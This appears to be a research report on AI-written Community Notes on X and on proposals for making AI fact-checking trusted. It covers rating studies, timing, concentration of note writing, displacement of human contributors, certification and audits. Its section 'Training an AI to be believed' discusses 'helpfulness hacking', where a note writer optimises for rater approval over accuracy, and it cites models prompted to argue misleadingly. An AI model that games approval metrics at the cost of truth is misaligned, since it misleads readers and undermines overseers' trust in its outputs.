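The difference in quality between the AI and human notes was small enough that many people did not notice it. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note received the higher rating in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

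All the AI notes carried the AI label, so the study can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. A right-leaning rater might have rated the same note higher or lower without the label.

### Late notes and few ratings

Although raters preferred the AI's notes on average, X showed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's.

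Early notes collect more ratings. The median human note in the study had 51, and the median AI note had 22. X's algorithm pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome the pull. Suppose, for illustration, that the pull works like ten extra ratings that each say the note has no merit. A note that deserves a score of 0.30 would then get 0.21 after 22 ratings and 0.25 after 51, so a late note can miss the threshold even if it is as good as an early one.

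Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes now scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 against 0.18), and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Under this method, 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have scored high enough to be shown, a gap too small to mean much. Both percentages are low because the method discards most of the ratings.

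Li and Bakker checked whether people who rate every note on a post are unusual, and found that they resembled other raters in politics and leniency. They also compared notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. X showed 21.6% of these AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, again with no clear difference. With equal exposure, then, AI notes were about as likely to appear as human notes.

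The timing problem has since eased, and for some AI writers it has reversed. In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, a tenth of the posts in the largest feed for AI writers appeared there within nine minutes of publication. On posts where SpaceXAI's writer and someone else both proposed notes that survived, SpaceXAI's came first 60% of the time. Raw comparisons from this later period could therefore overstate the AI's performance.

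### Seven months of AI notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) covers every AI writer, rather than just one, from September 2025 to March 2026. Purnell wrote it for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, and uses the results to argue against government regulation of content moderation, but the counts come from public data that anyone can check.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
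|---|---|---|
| Number written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Shown on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Undecided | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| No status recorded yet | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Shown, as a share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

X showed AI notes twice as often as human notes in Purnell's study, but it showed human notes more often in Li and Bakker's. The studies' different choices of posts probably explain much of this conflict. Purnell compared all AI notes with all human notes, but AI writers receive only posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone sees. In addition, 17.6% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading, which AI writers can't do. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, where the human success rate was 18.0%, about double the rate for human notes in general.

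X also screens AI writers more strictly than people and lets successful AI writers write more, so the pooled AI figure gives extra weight to the best systems. Li and Bakker's writer, at 13.1%, did worse than the AI average in Purnell's data. An earlier analysis found a smaller gap. Columbia Journalism Review reported in November 2025 that among notes with a verdict, raters seemed to find AI and human notes helpful equally often, though quality varied between AI writers.

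Purnell prefers to count only notes with a verdict, because a good note that nobody has rated should not count as a failure. On that measure, the AI succeeds 88.8% of the time (5,673 of 6,391 notes). But the measure also leaves out some notes that many people have rated, because X blocks a note supported mainly by one political side and lists it as undecided, not rejected.

Of the 22,499 undecided AI notes, only 7,040 simply lacked ratings. X had blocked the other 15,459, almost half of everything the AI writers produced. Adding the blocked notes to those with a verdict lowers the AI's success rate from 88.8% to 26%. Purnell doesn't give the same breakdown for human notes, so their rate can't be corrected this way.

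Some blocked notes may be accurate and fair. Purnell explains that a note can fail because people on the other side never rated it, not only because they disliked it. But a measure that ignores notes without support from both sides leaves out the failures that matter most for a system meant to convince people who usually disagree.

The same problem affects Purnell's forecast that X would show another 6,193 AI notes if volunteers rated the 7,040 neglected ones. The forecast assumes X would show nearly nine in ten of them. If X showed them at the same rate as the notes people have already rated, it would add about 1,800.

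Deleted notes also distort rates calculated only from notes that received a verdict. SpaceXAI's writer deletes many weak notes before raters can reject them, so those notes never receive a bad verdict. Miller and colleagues account for this in their comparison by counting deleted notes as low-quality.

Political notes are closer to the voter's case. X showed 15.8% of the AI's political notes, compared with 5.7% of human-written ones. The choice of posts also affects these figures, but they make it unlikely that the AI's success comes only from easy subjects.

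### What raters' approval leaves out

Community Notes raters are volunteers who signed up to judge fact-checks. A person who distrusts AI may never join, or may skip the notes with purple text. The right-leaning raters in Li and Bakker's study also chose to take part, so they poorly represent right-leaning readers who avoid the system.

People can also approve a note without being persuaded by it. A rater may already know that the money went to a county road and approve the note because it says so clearly, whereas the voter starts out thinking that the headline is probably true. Neither Li and Bakker nor Purnell asked readers what they believed before and after seeing a note. Like the studies of mixed juries, they measured whether people accept a process or its product.

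Approval also doesn't prove that a note is accurate, and neither study had experts check the AI's claims. In both, people who criticised a note were about as likely to call it incorrect whether an AI or a human had written it. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that sample contained human-written notes, not AI-written ones.

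The evidence on what readers do is better. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and others in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared under a post. Readers may have stopped believing the post, or they may have been embarrassed to share it with a correction attached. The experiment closest to the voter's situation, which X's public data can't replace, would show distrustful readers the same note with and without an AI label and measure how much they believe the post.

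Many posts never get a visible note, and the notes that do appear are often late. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites findings that notes historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred. ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox* looked at popular false claims about two hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% of the sampled posts received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

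Posts on divisive subjects are less likely to get an approved note because the algorithm requires agreement among raters who usually disagree. Among posts people had asked Grok about, Bobek and colleagues found that the odds of receiving an approved note were about 29% lower for political posts than for otherwise similar ones. The first approved note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post, while Grok usually answered within three minutes of a request. The agreement requirement is the basis for a note's claim to fairness, but it also means that readers often see Grok's unreviewed answer before an approved note, or never see a note at all.

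Unapproved notes occasionally do harm. Columbia Journalism Review described a case in which an AI writer gave the wrong date for a protest video. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread until a senator's post repeated the error.

### A few accounts write most of the notes

By October 2025, more than 280,000 people had written at least one note, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. Indicator later reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes X showed in the first three weeks of May 2026. The largest single source is SpaceXAI, which owns X. In June 2026, its AI writer, which uses several accounts, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown.

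Purnell warned that a few anonymous operators could introduce a consistent slant or find ways to exploit the algorithm. Someone who distrusts Musk may find it no more reassuring that the main operator is SpaceXAI. The company has published the code for its AI note writer, and the same human raters evaluate its notes as everyone else's. These safeguards make it hard to publish a note that only one side accepts.

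Ratings of individual notes offer less protection against a slanted choice of posts, which people also complain about in human fact-checkers. An AI that accurately corrected only one party's falsehoods could win approval from both sides for every note. X reduces this risk by drawing posts from users' requests, though SpaceXAI's writer then decides which of those posts to write about.

X has also tried notes that Grok drafts and people give feedback on. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that the feedback improved these notes, but X showed them less often than notes written by humans alone or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

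### Whether AI drives human contributors away

Purnell found no sign that AI writers were displacing people. Over the study's six complete months, the number of AI-written notes rose from 93 a month to 8,109, while people wrote about 60,000 to 70,000 each month.

Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou reached a less reassuring conclusion in a working paper that Indicator describes. They used data from the three months before the Grok chatbot launched on X to project participation in Community Notes without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes but did not claim that Grok had caused it.

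The two findings are compatible because they concern different systems and periods. Zhou and Hou studied Grok, a chatbot that answers users directly and arrived in March 2025, while Purnell studied AI note writers that arrived six months later. People could have left when Grok gave them a quicker way to check a post, after which the number of human notes levelled off. Zhou and Hou's method also can't rule out that something else changed on X at the same time.

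Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no more or less likely to receive an approved note, and they see the two systems as complementary. But if people lost interest in Community Notes as a whole, notes would become rarer on every post, and a comparison between posts would not detect the decline. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found weaknesses in how the programme recruits and keeps authors, which gives some reason for concern.

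SpaceXAI's more recent figures could mean that AI notes add to human ones or that they displace them. Miller and colleagues call AI notes an addition, because 42% of posts with an approved note had no human proposal. They infer that people saw the AI note, liked it and decided not to write another. But if some of those people would otherwise have written a note themselves, the AI notes displaced human ones.

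The totals are also consistent with a drop in the number of human-written notes shown. X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. If SpaceXAI's writer still produced 52% of them, as it had in June, everyone else had 89 notes shown for every 100 that people had before. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so the number of human notes shown would have fallen by more than a tenth. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months, and people may have written as many notes as before but had fewer shown because AI writers posted first.

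Losing raters would do more damage than losing writers. AI can write the missing notes, but under X's current rules only people can approve them, and each note needs raters from both sides.

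## Proposals for AI fact-checking across a whole society

X's system for AI notes closely follows a proposal that appeared a few months before X introduced AI writers. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued that people and AI should both write notes but only people should rate them. Three of these researchers worked on Community Notes at X. In their view, people trust a note because of who evaluated it rather than who drafted it, so AI could do much of the writing without reducing trust in the system.

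They also want to use the ratings to train the AI. A model would learn to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft note and combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score. The AI writer would then learn to write notes that score well.

Field data support part of this, since raters across the political spectrum found AI-written notes helpful at least as often as human-written ones. But nobody has measured whether readers who distrust AI believe a note more because people approved it.

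Li and colleagues expect AI to produce more notes than people can rate. They suggest attaching an approved note to other posts that make the same claim. However, a note on a post that doesn't need one could damage trust, and critics of Li and Bakker's AI notes often complained that the post didn't need a note.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such notes to the whole internet. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, estimates that checking a post would cost one to ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Some notes would appear as soon as an AI predicted that a broad range of readers would find them helpful, before real readers had reacted. This would reduce the delays that limit Community Notes. But if Li and colleagues are right about where trust comes from, a note that no human has approved will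 be no more credible than any other AI answer.

### Certifying truthful AI

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed two kinds of outside body. Certification bodies would assess whether AI systems reliably tell the truth, and adjudication bodies would rule on particular statements when somebody challenges them. Industry or government could set these up.

Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty, which means saying only what one believes, from truthfulness, which means saying only what is true. Adjudicators can check a statement against the world more easily than against a model's beliefs. A rule that required only honesty would also leave a loophole, because a system rewarded for a useful falsehood might come to believe it and so comply with the rule.

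No system can always be right, so the standard would forbid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. It could become stricter as the technology improved. A chatbot that told the voter her headline was true would probably be negligent if the state's accounts were online, but the mistake might be excusable if the story was an hour old and the accounts were still secret. Many of the errors Full Fact found concerned breaking news, so a certified chatbot could still make some of them.

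The standard would also miss answers that mislead with true statements. GPT-4o could still give such answers when Costello and colleagues told it to be accurate.

Certification could do some good without being credible to the public. Penalties for negligent falsehoods might make companies' chatbots more accurate even if no user had heard of the certifier. But the certifier would need the trust of a voter who distrusts AI in order to persuade her, and no experiment has tested whether an institution's endorsement makes people believe an AI.

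Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the certifiers and use them for censorship or propaganda. They propose limiting this risk by targeting only egregious untruths, letting AI suggest unconventional theories, and not tying adjudicators closely to past rulings. The US order against "woke AI" shows how hard it is to avoid the appearance of political capture, because its main example of bias is one-sided.

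### Agreeing on a method before the verdicts

In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden, who also worked on *Truthful AI*, suggests seeking early agreement on which AI methods are reliable. He observes that on many controversies nobody yet knows which side an AI's investigation would favour, so people might be able to agree on a method. They might also be more inclined to trust it later if they had called it reliable in public. Philosophers call a choice made without knowing whom it will benefit a choice behind a veil of ignorance.

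One of his proposals is a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to advise on policy, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress an alternative to budget figures from the president's staff. He also suggests asking sceptics what would convince them, but warns that people are poor at predicting their own reactions. Few Americans told AP-NORC that verification by an AI would be likely to convince them, yet AI verdicts influenced most groups in experiments.

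The plan assumes that people who accept a method in advance will still accept it when its conclusions go against them. Trust in federal agencies swung in opposite directions among Democrats and Republicans when the presidency changed hands, which gives some reason to doubt this. Finnveden thinks the Congressional Budget Office has been fairly successful, but it mainly has to satisfy legislators, not a distrustful public.

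People can also guess more easily now than when he wrote which party an AI fact-checker would favor. Americans of both parties have judged most leading chatbots to lean left, and Grok and Perplexity have rated more Republican posts than Democratic ones inaccurate. The parties may now find it easier to agree in advance to AI fact-checking on questions they have not yet taken up.

Finnveden's later essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), addresses partisanship by suggesting that institutions with different political affiliations could each verify the same AI, or each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. The voter would then need to trust only an institution on her own side. However, that institution would need considerable technical skill to do more than repeat what the company told it.

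Most people will not seek out such tools, as Forethought acknowledges in *Design Sketches*. Forethought hopes the tools will work mainly by deterrence. If a browser displayed each politician's record of false statements, politicians might make fewer of them, which would help even people who never looked at the records. But a politician loses little from a bad record that only his opponents believe, so deterrence also depends on whether his own supporters find the record credible.

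### A pull towards expert opinion

Some writers think ordinary chatbots are already bringing people's beliefs closer together. Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that social media shows each person a different version of events, while a chatbot gives nearly everyone the same answer. He describes what happened on X after an immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, and it said she had not, which displeased many of the conservatives who had come to the discussion through Musk.

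The philosopher Dan Williams calls language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). The economics writer Noah Smith has made a similar argument. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that a few companies build the leading models from overlapping data and train them to follow mainstream expert opinion. It suggests that when the models are wrong, they usually err towards the mainstream rather than the fringe.

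This argument assumes that people will give weight to a chatbot that contradicts them and will keep using it afterwards. Experiments support the first assumption better than the second. People changed their minds after talking to AI systems they distrusted, but when they had a choice, most liberals and conservatives picked the bot on their own political side.

The chatbots also agree with each other more on facts than on opinions. Perplexity's model agreed with most of Grok's clear verdicts in Wack and Warren's data, but Grok and GPT nearly always picked opposite parties when Convovo made them choose candidates. If this pattern holds, chatbots could lead voters to agree more about where the flood money went without agreeing more about how to vote.

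John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* has also argued that chatbots bring their users' views closer together. UnHerd (2026) objects that he ignores sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. If a chatbot agrees with each user, millions of people can use the same model and their views can still diverge. UnHerd also objects that research with simulated users is an unproven substitute for studying real ones.

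The effect may also be small. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still see little political news even when AI is widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

### From one session to a whole public

In most experiments, everyone in the treatment group sees the AI's verdict, but in ordinary life a fact-check helps only those who come across it, accept its source and receive a correct verdict. The table gives hypothetical figures for 10,000 people who have each encountered a claim they are unsure about.

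| Case | See a check | Accept the source, if they see it | Verdicts that are correct | People who believe a correct verdict | People who believe a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 50% | 85% | 850 | 150 |
| Twice the reach | 40% | 50% | 85% | 1,700 | 300 |
| More credible source | 20% | 75% | 85% | 1,275 | 225 |
| More accurate system | 20% | 50% | 95% | 950 | 50 |
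| Breaking news | 20% | 50% | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Breaking news, more credible source | 20% | 75% | 40% | 600 | 900 |

At the starting point, the AI helps 700 more people than it misleads. Greater credibility raises that difference to 1,050 when the system is usually right. On breaking news, where this system is usually wrong, it misleads 200 more people than it helps, and greater credibility raises that difference to 300.

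Doubling the reach gives the best result in the table, but that figure may be too high because people who don't yet see checks may be avoiding them. If only 30% of the newly reached people accepted the source, 1,360 people would believe a correct verdict, not 1,700.

Politicians can lower acceptance further by attacking the AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, warnings about bias lowered acceptance within a single session. Forethought expects people with poor accuracy records to attack any tool that publishes those records, and perhaps to build rival tools.

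Owners can also steer a chatbot. In 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media were biased. The Argument reports that Grok began praising Hitler within days and that xAI reversed many of the changes. This crude attempt failed in public, but a careful one might not. The partisan bots that He and colleagues built show how little a careful owner would need to change.

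Mass use also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose a million people each consult a different source, every source is right about 90% of claims, and their errors are independent. About 100,000 people will then be wrong about any given claim. If all million instead ask one equally accurate chatbot, they can all be wrong about the same 10% of claims. The average number of mistakes is the same, but only the shared chatbot could swing a vote by misleading the majority. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, according to The Argument, and rival chatbots may share some of its mistakes because they learn from much of the same material.

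Chatbots also depend on people to find things out. Columbia Journalism Review's *Study Guide Supremacy* (2025) points out that many models learn from journalism but do not follow its standards when they repeat it. The Argument cites a study from early 2026 in which AI summaries reduced clicks from search pages to other websites by 38%. If news organisations lose income along with those readers, fewer reporters will examine a state's accounts, and chatbots do worst on claims that nobody has checked. Some AI companies, including OpenAI, pay news publishers for their work. Columbia Journalism Review reported that xAI had no such agreements when Grok-3 was new.

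### Training an AI to be believed

The most serious objection to making AI credible is that its builders may learn to make it persuasive without making it accurate. Finnveden notes that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that tools trained on what people find helpful could drift from the truth without anyone noticing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it.

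Li and colleagues recognise the same danger in their own proposal and call it "helpfulness hacking". Suppose an AI writer can produce either a blunt note that is 95% likely to be accurate and would be approved by 60% of raters, or a smoother one that is 80% likely to be accurate and would be approved by 70%. Training on approval favours the smoother note. SpaceXAI already trains part of its AI writer on what raters found helpful.

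Experiments have found several easy ways to gain trust. Links raise it slightly, even though few people open them, and gentler wording can raise it but make the verdict less clear. Misleading answers may not reduce users' trust, since people whom a chatbot had misled about conspiracy theories trusted AI more afterward.

Optimists reply that AI companies profit from accuracy, which Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) gives as a reason to expect better of them than of social media companies. A reader of Smith's blog, Noahpinion, adds that many people pay for chatbots and can easily switch to another. But Brady and Finkel's *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* argues that a free product funded by advertising makes money by capturing attention. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced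 in January 2026 that it planned to test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT.

Both incentives can operate in the same company. A programmer soon finds out when a chatbot's code doesn't work and may cancel his subscription, but a voter may never find out that the chatbot was wrong about a governor. The commercial reward for accuracy is therefore weakest on the claims people most need checked.

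A published accuracy record could make up for some of this. Finnveden proposes that independent evaluators report how often an AI's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether it contradicts itself to different audiences. He also suggests testing whether people answer questions about a subject better after discussing it with the AI, which measures what they learned rather than how much they liked the answer.

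Another of his measures is how much better an AI is at persuading people of true things than of false ones. The experiments by Costello and colleagues allow a rough version. Dividing each model's effect when it argued against conspiracy theories by its effect when it argued for them gives:

| Model | Effect against the theories ÷ effect for them |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 2.4 |
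| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7 |

A high ratio means that the AI has more influence when it is right than when it is wrong. The ratios depend on the theories people chose and on the models' instructions to mislead people, so they don't show how these models behave in ordinary use. But they show that an evaluator can measure truth and persuasion together, and that one instruction can change the result greatly.

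Outside auditors could also run what Forethought calls flip tests, in which they swap only the party or company named in a question and see whether the answer changes. An AI company could train its model to pass a fixed test, so Forethought recommends varying the methods. Organisations that cannot afford to build a leading AI may still be able to audit one, and an open record of their tests would let others check their work.

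Competition alone is a weaker safeguard because, if people choose a chatbot for its politics, a company can win customers by agreeing with them. Rivals would do more for accuracy if they published one another's mistakes. Finnveden also suggests banning payments to AI companies for favourable treatment, but he warns that a law against false statements by AI could become a political weapon.

### Why some distrust is worth keeping

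Even an accurate AI might do harm if everyone believed it. In the mid-1960s, 90% of American televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts, according to a history that Matthews quotes. The networks gave the country a shared picture of events, but relied largely on officials for it. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against racial segregation on buses. Vox adds that the same broad trust in institutions helped the government wage a war "in the name of lies".

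A trusted AI could be harder to correct than the networks were. Forethought uses "trust lock-in" to describe people relying on a poor tool that keeps recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Evans and colleagues fear that an official test of truth could preserve beliefs that later evidence would have overturned.

General distrust protects against this, but it also leads people to reject true statements, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed. Evans and colleagues point out that people who cannot tell true statements from false ones have no other way to avoid the falsehoods.

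A society can get much of the benefit of distrust from a few people who check. Suppose one reader in 1,000 opens the source behind a verdict and compares the two. If 3,000 people read the same public note, the chance that at least one of them checks it is 95%. If a chatbot gives its verdict privately to one person, the chance is one in 1,000.

For this to work, checkers need a way to report mistakes publicly. Companies could help by publishing their chatbots' verdicts on claims that many people ask about. The checkers would also have to come from both parties, since the governor's opponents have little reason to look for mistakes in a verdict against him.
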